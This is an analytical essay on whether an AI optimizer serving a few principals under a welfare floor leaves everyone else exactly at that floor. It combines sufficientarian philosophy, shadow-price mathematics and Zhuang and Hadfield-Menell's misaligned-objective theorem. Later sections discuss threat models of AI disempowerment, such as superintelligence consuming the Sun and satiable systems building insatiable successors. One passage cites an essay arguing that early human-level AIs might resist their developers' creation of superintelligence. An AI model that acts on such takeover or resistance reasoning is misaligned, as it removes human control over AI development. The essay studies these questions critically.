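# Whether principals' gains above a welfare floor require holding others down

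## What is the argument that a welfare floor turns into a ceiling?

A welfare floor is a minimum level of welfare below which a decision-maker may not let anyone fall. Welfare states and many statements of basic rights set such minimums. According to one argument, when the decision-maker is a powerful AI system that serves only some of the people it affects, the floor becomes a ceiling for everyone else. The system would give them exactly the minimum, because anything more would leave the people it serves with less of what they want.

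Suppose a company's owners run an AI system that can direct a large part of an economy, including its land, factories and investment. They have given the system one goal, to do as well as possible for them, and one restriction, that nobody else's standard of living may drop below a set level. The owners are the system's principals, the people whose goals it serves. The non-principals, or "others", are the people whom the system affects but whose goals it does not serve. The system is an optimizer, meaning that it compares the available plans and carries out the one that scores best on its goal.

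The word "principal" comes from economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies the term to AI more broadly, so that people whom a system merely affects can also count as principals. The argument about floors requires the narrower sense because it depends on the difference between the people a system serves and those it only affects. LaCroix recognises this difference in different terms, noting that a system can perform almost perfectly, and transparently, while pursuing one group's goals at another's expense.

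### The premises

Call the argument the saturation argument. It runs as follows.

1. The principals always want more. However much they have, further resources would serve their goals better.
2. Whatever others receive above the floor could have served the principals instead.
3. Apart from the floor, the objective gives no weight to the welfare of others.
4. The optimizer finds the best plan that the floor permits, and carries it out.
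5. Therefore others end exactly at the floor.

Suppose the system is considering a plan that leaves one non-principal a little above the floor. It could take the excess away without breaking the restriction. The principals could use the excess (premise 2), they would be better off for having it (premise 1), and nothing in the objective counts against taking it (premise 3). Taking the excess would therefore improve the plan, so a system that always picks the best plan (premise 4) will not leave it with the non-principal. The same reasoning applies to every person and every bit of excess, which produces the ceiling effect, where nobody but the principals has anything above the floor.

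In *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views*, Hickey (2023) imagines ten people who share 30 units of resources, with each person entitled to 2. The most that any one of them can then hold is 12, their own 2 plus the 10 left over. Hickey wants to show that anyone who believes in guaranteed minimums in a finite world may already be committed to some upper limit on what an individual can hold. But if one of the ten owns the AI system and aims to reach that limit, the owner ends up with 12 and the other nine get only their guaranteed 2 each.

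Economists would then call the floor a binding constraint, meaning that the optimizer would do better without it. Its shadow price is what the principals would gain if the floor dropped by one unit. With a floor of 1 instead of 2, the owner could take a unit from each of nine people, so the shadow price is 9. Now suppose that the owner wants exactly 8 units. This goal is satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources can fully meet it. After 8 units go to the owner and 18 to the floor, 4 are left. Lowering the floor would gain the owner nothing, so the constraint is slack and its shadow price is zero. The owner's goal doesn't determine what happens to the 4 spare units, since handing them out and wasting them score the same.

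Premise 2 amounts to the claim that everything others have above the floor is a transfer rather than a spillover. A transfer is a resource that goes to others although the principals could have used it themselves, and its opportunity cost is whatever the principals forgo by giving it up. A spillover is a benefit or harm that reaches others as a by-product of what the principals do for themselves. For example, if the principals drain a swamp to get rid of the mosquitoes around their own houses, the town next door loses its mosquitoes too, and the principals would gain nothing by bringing them back.

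This form of the argument is reconstructed from several sources and should not be attributed to any one author. Hickey comes closest to the first two premises. He argues that resources are finite, while human desire, imagination and competition for status provide "inexhaustible sources of want" that outrun supply even as technology increases it. Part of that competition is over positional goods, such as first place in a contest or a house on the only beach, whose value to their owner depends on having more than others or whose supply cannot grow. But Hickey is explaining why scarcity will persist for humanity at large. Premise 1 requires that a few people who own most of an economy would keep wanting more without end, which does not follow from his account.

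LaCroix's point about serving one group at the expense of another makes premise 3 conceivable, but it isn't evidence that anyone will build a system that gives outsiders no weight. Premise 4 is an idealisation. The argument needs it because a system that missed the best plan might leave others above the floor by accident.

### What a floor leaves open

A welfare floor divides outcomes into permitted and forbidden but doesn't rank the outcomes within either group. In Hickey's ten-person world, it permits both a plan that gives the owner 12 and everyone else 2 each, and an equal split of 3 each. Philosophers have argued for almost forty years about whether a theory of justice may also draw only that distinction.

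The argument concerns sufficientarianism, the view that justice requires that everyone has enough. Harry Frankfurt's classic statement of it, *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), holds that what matters morally is that each person has enough. If everyone did, it would be "of no moral consequence whether some had more than others" (quoted in Knight 2021, *Enough is too much*). For Frankfurt, having enough has to do with "meeting a standard rather than to reaching a limit" (quoted in Shields 2012, *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*). His minimum is therefore not meant to be a ceiling, though nothing in it prevents one.

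Paula Casal's 2007 article *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* distinguishes two claims in this position. The positive thesis is that it is important for people to live above a certain threshold, free from deprivation. The negative thesis is that certain further distributive requirements, such as equality or extra concern for the worse off, are irrelevant, at least above the threshold. In *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, Casal (2024) restates both theses and judges that a view combining them faces "decisive objections" when applied within a single generation.

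The best known of these is the indifference objection. Once everyone has enough, a believer in the negative thesis has no distributive complaint about any inequality, whatever its cause. Knight collects the standard cases. In Casal's, people born into wealthy families get contacts and opportunities while others "inherit little more than a name". In Larry Temkin's, two people who both have plenty apply for a job, and one is turned down because of race or religion. Nobody is poor in either case, yet something still seems wrong.

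In *Are human rights enough?*, the historian Moyn gives an example closer to the AI case. One man, Croesus, owns everything but insists on a floor of protection for everybody else. In the version printed in New Humanist (2018), the floor is generous and includes health care, food, water and even vacations. Croesus does this partly out of magnanimity and partly because he needs some of these people to maintain his estate. The owners of an AI system might have neither reason, and the saturation argument assumes they have neither.

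The negative thesis and premise 3 are different claims, although both give others nothing above the floor. A variation on one of Knight's examples shows the difference. The threshold is 100, and three people can have either 200, 200 and 99, or 300, 100 and 100. Anyone who gives absolute priority to people having enough must choose the second distribution, because it is the only one in which everyone has enough. Knight finds this unfair to the person in the middle, who loses 100 units so that somebody else can gain one.

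If the 99 is raised to 100, everyone has enough in both distributions, and Frankfurt has no preference between them. According to Knight, most present-day sufficientarians give priority to people having enough, but once that is settled they can let equality or concern for the worse off decide, so they can prefer 200, 200 and 100. An optimizer whose only principal is the first person picks 300, 100 and 100. The negative thesis therefore removes one objection to the ceiling, but it gives nobody a reason to create it. That reason has to come from the principals' goals.

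Shields replaces the negative thesis with the shift thesis, which he restates in *Reply to Critics* (2017). The shift thesis holds that our reasons to give someone one more unit of a good may weaken gradually as she becomes better off, but once she has enough, their weight abruptly starts to change at a different rate.

Shields describes two ways in which reasons can shift at the threshold. A reason may be satiable, so that it no longer applies once a person has what it called for. Or a reason that weakens with every extra unit may come to weigh less than one that stays constant. In his illustration, the constant reason has a weight of 5. The weakening reason outweighs it while the person has little, and the threshold is where the two weights are equal. The negative thesis is therefore only one extreme kind of shift, from some distributive reasons to none. Shields prefers views on which some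 distributive reason still applies above the threshold.

Shields does not settle which reason that is. Vandamme (2017), in *Why not More Equality?*, reads this as possible agnosticism about the inequalities that remain. Shields replies that he is silent on the matter, and that a sufficiency principle could be at most one part of a full account of justice. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, defines sufficientarianism by the priority it gives to benefits below the threshold. He also allows that an egalitarian, utilitarian or other principle may govern what lies above it.

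A philosopher who proposes a welfare floor can leave the treatment of people above it to another principle. In an optimizer, the objective already determines whatever the floor doesn't restrict. If the designers included nothing about others in the objective, leaving the question open has the same effect as deciding that others' welfare above the floor does not count.

### Widerquist's social maximum

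In *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, Widerquist (2010) reaches a conclusion that sounds like the ceiling effect, but both the conclusion and the argument for it are quite different.

Widerquist starts from an example by the philosopher Roger Crisp. A society can spend some resources either on relieving the pain of a few badly off people or on giving one chocolate each to a very large number of rich people. Crisp thinks the society should relieve the pain however many rich people there are, which means that chocolates for the rich must count for nothing against pain relief. Widerquist responds by making the same choice repeatedly. He adds three factual hypotheses, which he considers uncontroversial but offers no evidence for. The first is that a society can give every healthy person a sufficient income. The second is that it cannot bring everyone up to the threshold of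 sufficiency in health and safety even if it spends all it has, because rare diseases, accidents and crimes will remain. The third is that further spending on health and safety will still lift more people to the threshold.

If the government lowers the speed limit by one mile per hour, drivers lose a trivial amount of convenience and a few people escape death or serious injury, so Crisp's principle makes the change obligatory. Each further reduction is obligatory for the same reason, until the roads are completely safe, there are no cars, or slower traffic does so much economic damage that it pushes more people below the threshold than it saves. The same reasoning would end the chocolate industry, unless cocoa could be transported without any risk of a serious accident. Eventually all spare resources go to harder and harder cases, and nobody consumes anything above the sufficiency level.

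Widerquist calls his target the negative thesis, but his version covers more than the ban on egalitarian reasoning above the threshold. It also covers trade-offs between people above the threshold and people below it, and the absolute priority it gives those below turns the floor into a ceiling. Knight attacks the same priority with the example of a new airport terminal that would give ten million passengers a year shorter queues and nicer surroundings, but whose construction would probably seriously injure a handful of workers. Knight thinks building it is permissible. Widerquist could agree, since he presents the social maximum as a reason to give small benefits to the well off at least some weight.

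In Widerquist's world the cap applies to everyone, including the rich, and the money goes to people below the threshold, whereas in the saturation argument the cap applies only to non-principals and the money goes to the principals. Widerquist's argument also depends on a minimum that no amount of spending can secure for everybody, while the saturation argument requires one that the system can secure and still leave a surplus for the principals to take.

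Suppose the company's owners define their floor as a level of overall welfare, with no exception for illness or accident. On Widerquist's hypotheses, the system then has no permitted plan. If the owners soften the rule to "as close to the floor as possible" but keep its absolute priority, spending on the hard cases will use up the owners' profits. Casal also sees the difficulty, and speaks of "adequate protection" for all individuals because nothing can bring certain patients up to sufficiency. The saturation argument needs roughly that kind of floor, a living standard that the system can provide and that includes medical care without promising that the care will work.

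### Two questions about the outcome

Talk of a floor turning into a ceiling confuses whether others get less than they could with whether they get only the minimum. In the earlier example of ten people and 30 units, if the owner ends with 7.5 and the others with 2.5 each, the others have less than the 3 an equal split would give them, but more than the floor. Their interests conflict with the owner's, but the floor has not become a ceiling.

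If the stock is cut to 20 units, everyone, including the owner, gets exactly 2. The others have only the minimum, but the owner's gains do not keep them there, because they could have more only if the owner fell below the floor. Proof that principals gain at the expense of others would not establish that others are stuck at the minimum, because they could lose out to principals and still be comfortably above the floor.

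## Under what conditions does an optimizer push others exactly to the floor?

The ten people in the earlier examples shared a fixed stock, so whatever one of them held was lost to the rest. Most plans for running an economy also change how much there is to share. To allow for that, let x be a plan that the AI system could carry out, P(x) the principals' utility under the plan, W(x) the welfare of others, and f the floor. The system's problem is then to

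maximize P(x) subject to W(x) ≥ f.

Without a floor, the system would carry out the principals' preferred plan, meaning whichever plan makes P largest. If a preferred plan gives others at least f, the floor permits it, so removing the floor would change nothing and the floor is slack. If every preferred plan gives others less than f, the system has to choose a plan that is worse for the principals, and the floor binds.

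Whether the floor binds depends on how well off others would be if the principals were free to ignore their welfare. Others might then be destitute, but not necessarily, because even principals who care nothing for them may do better when they are healthy, skilled or peaceful.

### A worked example

Suppose others receive t units of resources, and the principals keep

R + 2k√t − t.

R is what the principals would have if others received nothing. The last term is the t units that go to others. The middle term is what the principals gain because others are better off, and k measures how much others' welfare helps the principals. Because of the square root, each further unit that others receive helps the principals less than the one before. The formula is an illustration, not an estimate of any real economy.

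Giving others one more unit takes 1 from the principals and returns about k/√t to them. This return is more than 1 while √t is less than k, so the principals gain by giving more until √t = k. Their preferred t is therefore k².

Let R be 100 and the floor 40. If k = 10, the principals' preferred plan gives others 100 and leaves the principals with 200. The floor has no effect, and others get two and a half times the minimum even though nobody has given their welfare any weight. If k = 2, the principals would prefer to give others only 4, which would leave the principals with 104, but the floor rules that out. Their best permitted plan gives others exactly 40 and leaves the principals with 85.3.

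| R | k | t the principals prefer | t with a floor of 40 | Principals keep, no floor | Principals keep, with floor | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 40 | 104 | 85.3 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 6 | 36 | 40 | 136 | 135.9 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 4 | 40 | 1,004 | 985.3 | 0.68 |

In every row, others end up with the larger of k² and the floor. When k = 2, the floor raises them from 4 to 40, so the phrase "the floor becomes a ceiling" is a little misleading, because it suggests that the floor holds people down. Others get no more than 40 because the principals gain nothing from making them better off. A higher floor would leave others with more, up to about 149, at which point the principals would have nothing left.

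The last row has ten times the R of the second, but all 900 extra units go to the principals. The t they prefer depends on how a loss of 1 compares with a return of k/√t, and R appears in neither. A larger total could still help others indirectly, for instance if growth raised k or led someone to set a higher floor.

The two groups can want different things even when the floor is slack. When k = 10, others would like more than 100, and the principals could give them as much as 583 before running out, but each unit beyond 100 makes the principals worse off. The loss is small at first, and the principals lose only 0.24 by moving others from 100 to 110.

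### The shadow price

When the floor binds in this example, its shadow price is 1 − k/√f, which is the last unit given to others minus what the principals get back from it. With k = 2 and a floor of 40, the shadow price is 0.68, and lowering the floor to 39 would let the principals keep 85.98 instead of 85.30.

The shadow price is accurate only for small changes. At 0.68 a unit, lowering the floor 36 units, from 40 to the principals' preferred 4, should gain them 24.6. They actually gain 18.7, because the price falls as the floor comes down and reaches zero at 4. In general, the shadow price overstates what principals would gain from a large cut in the floor and understates what they would lose from a large increase.

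In the row with k = 6, others are exactly at the floor, as they are when k = 2, but the principals lose almost nothing by keeping them there. The ceiling effect can therefore occur whether the conflict between the groups is severe or trivial, and the shadow price distinguishes the two cases.

There is a more general way to define the price. Drop the rule, and let the system choose any plan it likes, but add λ points to its score for every unit by which others exceed the floor and subtract λ for every unit by which they fall short. The score of a plan is then

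P(x) + λ(W(x) − f).

In many problems, some λ makes the highest possible score equal to the principals' utility under the original rule. Mathematicians call this strong duality, and that λ is the shadow price. With k = 2 and λ = 0.68, a system with no floor would give others 40.

One consequence is a condition known as complementary slackness, which Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Let x* be the best plan that the floor permits. By strong duality, P(x*) equals the highest score that any plan can reach at the shadow price. The plan x* cannot score above the highest score, so

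P(x*) ≥ P(x*) + λ(W(x*) − f).

Neither λ nor W(x*) − f is negative, so their product has to be zero:

λ(W(x*) − f) = 0.

If the shadow price is positive, others are exactly at the floor, so if they are above it, the shadow price must be zero. The shadow price can also be zero when others are exactly at the floor. This happens in the example when k² is exactly 40, because the principals' preferred plan already puts others at the floor and removing the floor would make no difference to anyone.

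So far "others" have been a single group. If each person has a separate floor, each floor has its own shadow price, and the condition applies to each person separately. An engineer whose work the principals need may live far above the minimum while a retired neighbour lives exactly at it. In the ten-person world, the shadow price of 9 was the sum of nine individual prices of 1.

### When plans come in lumps

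If strong duality fails, a floor may bind while others remain above it. Suppose only two plans exist. Plan A gives the principals 10 and others 1, and plan B gives the principals 8 and others 5. With a floor of 3, the system has to choose B. The floor binds, since the principals lose 2, but others have 5. Strong duality fails here because no multiplier λ brings the higher of the two plans' scores down to the 8 that the principals get, where a plan's score is the principals' welfare plus λ times others' welfare minus the floor, or P + λ(W − 3). Both plans score 9 at λ = 0.5, and the better plan scores more than 9 at any other λ.

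Others do well here because no plan lies between A and B. If the system could move gradually from B towards A, it would do so until others fell to the floor of 3. A powerful optimizer will usually have many plans to choose from, so the gaps between them, and any accidental surplus for others, should be small.

The system can also fill the gap by tossing a coin between A and B, which gives others 3 and the principals 9 on average. If the floor applies to average welfare, the toss is allowed and strong duality holds again, with a shadow price of 0.5.

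Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove a general result of this kind for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that earn it reward. Their system maximizes one expected reward while keeping several others above set thresholds. They show that strong duality holds if the rewards are bounded and at least one policy strictly exceeds every threshold. This is not obvious, because the set of options in such problems can be very irregular. It holds because, for any two policies, there is a third whose long-run pattern of states and actions is a blend of theirs and whose expected rewards are the same blend.

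The floors in this result apply to expected welfare, which is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less, averaged over chance. In the coin toss, others have an expected welfare of 3 but a one-in-two chance of ending with 1. Someone who wants to guarantee a minimum to actual people should therefore apply it to each person and each outcome. A rule about averages protects others less and makes it easier for the system to take away any surplus they would have had.

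### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) contains the closest thing in the AI literature to a proof of the saturation argument, although the paper is about what happens when people give an AI system an incomplete description of what they want. It begins with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot to make an exception for food.

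In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and a human's utility rises with each of them. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that strictly increases in every attribute. C is like the use of a shared budget, with zero as the limit. Each attribute i also has a lower bound, b_i. The human gives a robot an objective that covers only some of the attributes and is continuous and strictly increasing in each one it covers. The robot then changes the world step by step until it can raise the objective no further.

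According to their first theorem, if this process settles on a final state, every attribute the objective leaves out is at its lower bound in that state. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose that in the final state some omitted attribute k is still above b_k.
2. Lower it by a small amount ε. Since C strictly increases in every attribute, C falls below zero, which means that there is now some unused room in the budget.
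3. Since C is continuous, the robot can use that room to raise one of the attributes in the objective, say j, by some small amount δ, and the state will still be feasible.
4. The objective rises with j and doesn't depend on k, so the new state scores higher.
5. The old state was therefore not the best one, and the robot would not have settled there.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system's objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can go below zero. The system ends with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total utility of 14.1. The designer would have preferred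 5 of each of the four, for a total of 20. If a rule requires at least 3 units of diversity and 3 of well-being, the system supplies exactly 3 of each, and the total rises to 18.8.

The theorem becomes the saturation argument if the attributes in the objective are the things the principals want, the omitted attributes are the welfare of each non-principal, and every lower bound b_k is the welfare floor. The same proof applies. In the paper, however, the omitted attributes are the principal's own interests, and the robot harms the person it was built to serve because its objective is mistaken. In the saturation argument, they are other people's welfare, and the objective may describe the principals' wishes perfectly.

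One remedy for a misspecified objective is to let the human inspect the world at regular intervals and replace the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a sequence of well-chosen objectives can lead to steady improvement if the robot does not move too fast. This works because the human notices when something they care about is getting worse, so it would not protect others from principals who don't care about them.

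*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) also proposes holding the omitted attributes constant. This remedy can be applied to people, where it amounts to protecting everyone's present standard of living. A referee for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, pointed out a drawback in the peer reviews on the paper's NeurIPS page. If the height of a growing tree is one of the omitted attributes, the robot has to keep cutting the tree back. Similarly, a rule that held other people's welfare constant would require the system to undo improvements they had made for themselves. A rule that their welfare may not fall below its present level avoids this, but that level is another floor, and the theorem applies to it in the same way.

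The theorem does not establish whether others are badly off where they end up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the result "is not surprising, and may not even be suboptimal". To show that an incomplete objective does serious damage, they need a second theorem with two further conditions. The lower bound of at least one omitted attribute must be low enough, and any sufficiently extreme change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. A decent welfare floor is designed to make the first condition fail, so non-principals could be exactly at their minimum, as the saturation argument predicts, and still live comfortably.

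### What the proof depends on

The proof assumes that every attribute uses up a shared resource, that the objective always rises with more of what it covers, and that the objective doesn't depend on the neglected attributes. A NeurIPS referee complained that the result relied heavily on the requirements of strict increase, and that a casual reader might think more was happening than really was. The complaint is fair, because the result follows from these assumptions in a few lines, so the interesting question is whether they hold.

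The first assumption is that others' welfare doesn't enter the objective. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report Neth's (2026) criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only objectives that omit some attributes altogether, whereas an objective might include every attribute in a simplified form. They extend the model to such objectives and find a condition under which some still lead to catastrophe, so including an attribute in the objective is not enough to protect it.

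The R, k, t example shows how much weight an objective must give others to lift them above a floor. Suppose the objective adds w points for each unit that others receive. The preferred t is then (k/(1 − w))². With k = 2 and w = 0.5, this is 16, so the floor of 40 still binds. Others rise above 40 only if w is greater than 0.68, which is the shadow price. A smaller weight reduces how much the optimizer would gain from lowering the floor, but doesn't change what anyone receives. The example doesn't show whether real principals would give others that much weight.

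The second assumption, that the objective always rises as the principals get more, fails for satiable goals. Let k be 2 and R be 100 again, but suppose the principals have no use for anything beyond 80. They can reach 80 with others at any level from the floor of 40 up to 47.6. All of these plans score the same, so the floor does not bind. If the principals want 90, they cannot get it while others have 40, so the floor binds as before. A satiable goal keeps the floor from binding only if the principals can fully meet it without breaching the floor.

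Here the size of R does matter. If R is 1,000 and the principals are content with 80, others could have anything from 40 to about 1,050. But as with the spare units in the ten-person world, nothing in the objective favours the top of that range.

Like premise 4 of the saturation argument, the proof assumes that the optimizer reaches the maximum, and some researchers propose building systems that stop short of it. Cross and colleagues favour designs such as quantilizers, which pick from some top fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the best. But stopping slightly short of the best plan does not give others much. With k = 2, R = 100 and a floor of 40, a system that accepted any plan worth at least 95 per cent of the maximum to the principals could leave others between 40 and 46.

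The assumption about resources is the strongest of the three. It allows mutual gains if the world starts out wasteful, with C(s) well below zero, because the robot can then improve every attribute at once by using the spare room. It excludes cases where raising one attribute creates room for another. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to the conference paper, describes the constraint more loosely, as one that "may prevent all attributes from concurrently being increased indefinitely". The example with k = 10 fits that description, because giving others more eventually leaves less for the principals. But it violates the formal assumption whenever others have less than 100, because their gains then also make room for gains by the principals. The theorem therefore fails for a floor of 40 and holds for a floor of 120.

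If raising others' welfare benefited the principals on balance at every level, the system would raise it as far as it could. An older, informal version of the theorem allows for this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that a system whose objective omits some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Those values can be high as well as low, and only the assumption about resources guarantees that others' welfare ends up at the minimum.

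Others' welfare may also have no effect on the principals. Suppose the principals keep 100 whatever others receive, and others can receive anything from 40 to 60. Here too the outcome is undetermined, and some arbitrary feature of the system will settle it. Even a powerful system may not be generous, although generosity would take nothing from the principals. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a formal study of AI systems with fixed goals, has to add a rule for breaking ties of this kind. Its agent picks whichever of the best outcomes comes first in a list drawn up in advance, and the order of that list need not have anything to do with anyone's welfare.

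The tie is also fragile. If each unit that others receive reduces the principals' gains by even a thousandth of a unit, the system gives others exactly 40. If each unit instead adds a thousandth of a unit to the principals' gains, others get 60. A perfect optimizer responds to the sign of the effect, however small, so a tiny loss pushes others to the floor just as a large one does. But principals who lose only a thousandth of a unit for each unit others receive have very little reason to resist a higher floor, and even slight concern for others written into the objective would outweigh the loss.

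## Does leaving others more cost the principals anything they want?

The saturation argument can work even in a very rich world if the principals have some use for what others hold above the floor, because even a tiny loss to the principals is enough to push others to the floor.

Many people find it absurd that the principals would have to give up anything they want in order to leave others more. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as reaches Earth, and an AI system that could build in space could collect most of it. Effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, commonly conclude that superintelligent AI would have no use for Earth's resources and would leave humanity alone. The same reasoning seems to apply to principals. If they had a star's output to use, they would not miss what it takes to keep everyone else comfortable.

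### The sunlight argument

The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a superintelligence would not leave Earth its sunlight merely because the loss would be small. Earth has a radius of 6.4 million metres and is 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), leaving a gap for Earth would reduce the energy it collects by that fraction. Yudkowsky compares this to the fortune of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, which he takes to be $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is about $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he wouldn't notice it was gone.

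Arnault is rich enough to pay, but his wealth gives him no reason to. Likewise, a superintelligence that leaves the gap has slightly less for everything else it wants, and it gains nothing in return unless it cares about something on Earth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem follows the same reasoning, though here the amount given up is very small.

Yudkowsky stresses that he is refuting only the inference from the size of the solar system to the safety of humanity. He grants that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted. So abundance alone protects nobody, but the rich could still have a reason to pay.

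Readers replied to this point in the essay's comments. One estimated that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, which is over a million times $77. Another argued that he turns down requests for $77 because billions of people could make them, whereas there is only one Earth to spare. A third pointed out that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has. None of these replies supports the abundance argument, since each relies on something the owner cares about. Yudkowsky's superintelligence cares about nobody, but the principals in the saturation argument are people, and even slight kindness on their part might outweigh a loss of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ if the system's objective reflected it.

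Abundance also means that a generous floor takes only a small share of resources. How much that helps depends on how the floor is defined. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A system whose floor covered only bodily survival could take nearly all of Earth's sunlight and still meet that floor.

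### When the cost is zero

If the principals' system discovers a cure for malaria, the formula is just as useful to them after everyone else has it. Economists call such goods non-rival, because one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Proofs, designs, weather forecasts and computer programs are also non-rival. Sunlight is not, because light that falls on a field cannot also fall on a solar collector. The premise that whatever others receive could have served the principals instead is therefore false for non-rival goods.

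But using a non-rival good often requires rival ones. Anyone can copy an AI model's file, but running the model takes chips and electricity. Similarly, somebody with the formula for the malaria drug still has to manufacture it. The principals may also lose sales if they give the formula away, but that matters only if their customers own something the principals want.

When sharing takes away nothing the principals want, a small side effect can decide whether the system shares. With knowledge, that effect may well favour sharing, because secrets leak and guarding them takes effort. A system that gives no weight to others' welfare will publish a formula if guarding it would use more of the principals' resources than publishing it, but will keep it secret if secrecy uses nothing and publishing takes even a little computing time.

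Principals can also leave physical resources to others without losing anything they want, if they have no way to use those resources. Power from a remote wind farm is no use to a data centre with no connection to it. Building a connection can also let both sides benefit from power that would otherwise be wasted. E&E News' *What AI data centers do — and don’t do — to electricity prices* describes a state where large new electricity users absorbed more of the local wind power, and prices fell even though demand had risen.

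Other resources cost more to take than they are worth. The scrap value of the copper wiring in an occupied house, for example, probably wouldn't pay for tearing open the walls, so the residents keep it whether or not anyone cares about them. This protection depends on technology, since cheap enough robots would make the wiring worth taking.

Technology can also reduce what the principals give up by sparing people. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay about humanity's prospects under superintelligent AI, compares humanity with endangered species. It attributes part of the difficulty of preserving a species to the work of noticing the harm and coordinating a response, which a superintelligence could do easily. The principals would still give up the matter and computing power that others use, so the comparison supports the claim that sparing people would require only a small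 sacrifice, but not that it would require none.

### Satiable and unsatiable goals

If the principals' goals are satiable, anything left after those goals are met can go to others without the principals losing anything they want. Many human wants look satiable. People want enough food, a comfortable home and good health, and some stop working after their first million dollars.

Yudkowsky doubts that this tells us much. Nobody has ever offered these people control of the universe, so their apparent contentment isn't good evidence of what they would do with it. He also argues that an objective with a hundred parts has no upper limit if even one part can always gain from a little more energy. He is describing AI systems whose objectives emerge from training, but the point applies equally to groups of principals. Suppose a system serves a thousand owners and maximizes the sum of their satisfaction.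 If 999 of them want a quiet retirement and the last wants as much computation as possible, the system can always increase the total by acquiring more computation.

Uncertainty can have the same effect. An owner who wants exactly 8 units has a satiable goal, but it stops being satiable if the owner also wants to be as certain as possible of still having them in a century, because each extra guard, backup or reserve makes failure a little less likely.

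Principals whose goals can never be fully satisfied would have a use for even the Sun. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay on what advanced AI would do with the solar system, notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. The physical limit on a computer's speed rises with its energy, most of which is in its mass. The essay therefore predicts that advanced AI will turn at least half of the Sun's mass-energy into computers and other machines, probably within 10,000 years.

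If that is right, $77 is the wrong figure, because it assumes that the Sun keeps shining and that only a small part of its light is at stake. Leaving Earth its natural sunlight might mean leaving much of the Sun unused, which would mean giving up far more than a gap in a Dyson sphere would. The system could still light Earth artificially and give up an amount closer to Yudkowsky's estimate.

### Could a satiable agent build an unsatiable one?

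Yudkowsky objects that a system designed to stop when its principals have enough may not stay that way. If it accepts any sufficiently good plan, it can accept a plan to build a successor that never stops. He compares it to a lazy person who finds that the laziest option is to build hard-working genies.

In the earlier example with a floor of 40, the principals had 1,000 units but were content with 80, and others could receive anything from 40 to about 1,050. If the system hands control to a successor that maximizes the principals' resources under the same floor, others get 40. If the floor restricts only the first system's direct actions, not its successor's, others may get less than 40.

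The objection shows only that a satiable system might build such a successor, since not building one would also be good enough for it. A designer could break the tie with a rule favouring plans that use fewer resources or create no new agents. Yudkowsky answers that training tends to produce the simplest objective that works, and an objective with limits on its reach is more complicated than one without. That is a reason to doubt that limits will arise by accident. It is a weaker argument against limits that designers add deliberately, though they would still have to make those limits last.

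A system that cares about reaching its target reliably also has a reason to refuse to build an insatiable successor. If the principals already have their 80, the successor could put that at risk without being able to improve on it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly argues that the first AI systems with human-level abilities might resist the creation of superintelligence because they would not yet know how to make it safe for anyone, including themselves. A commenter thinks this is unlikely and expects such systems to build it anyway.

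Yudkowsky's commercial version of the objection is harder to answer. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. A design that limits how much one system takes doesn't limit the next system or a rival company's. Similarly, principals who are content with 80 leave a surplus that less contented principals may take. Their moderation protects others only if something keeps those rivals out, which Yudkowsky thinks would require an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence.

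### When supply lags behind demand

The $77 figure is also for a finished Dyson sphere. To build one, the system would have to start with the land, mines, power stations and chip factories on Earth, which everyone else uses too. Others' share of the total is large at that stage, and leaving it to them slows the principals down. Patient principals might accept the delay, but impatient ones would consider it a serious loss.

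American data centres provide some evidence of how scarce a shared resource becomes when one fast-growing group of users draws on it. The evidence bears only on scarcity, because the data centres' owners are not running an economy under a welfare floor.

Extra demand from data centres has raised wholesale electricity prices. Grid operators generally run the cheapest power plants first, so higher demand brings more expensive plants into use and raises the price that every running plant receives. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) models 23 regional markets hour by hour and estimates that data centres had raised wholesale prices by 6.9 per cent nationally by 2025, and by 15 per cent in northern Virginia. Roughly half of the extra money goes to plants that would have produced the same power anyway.

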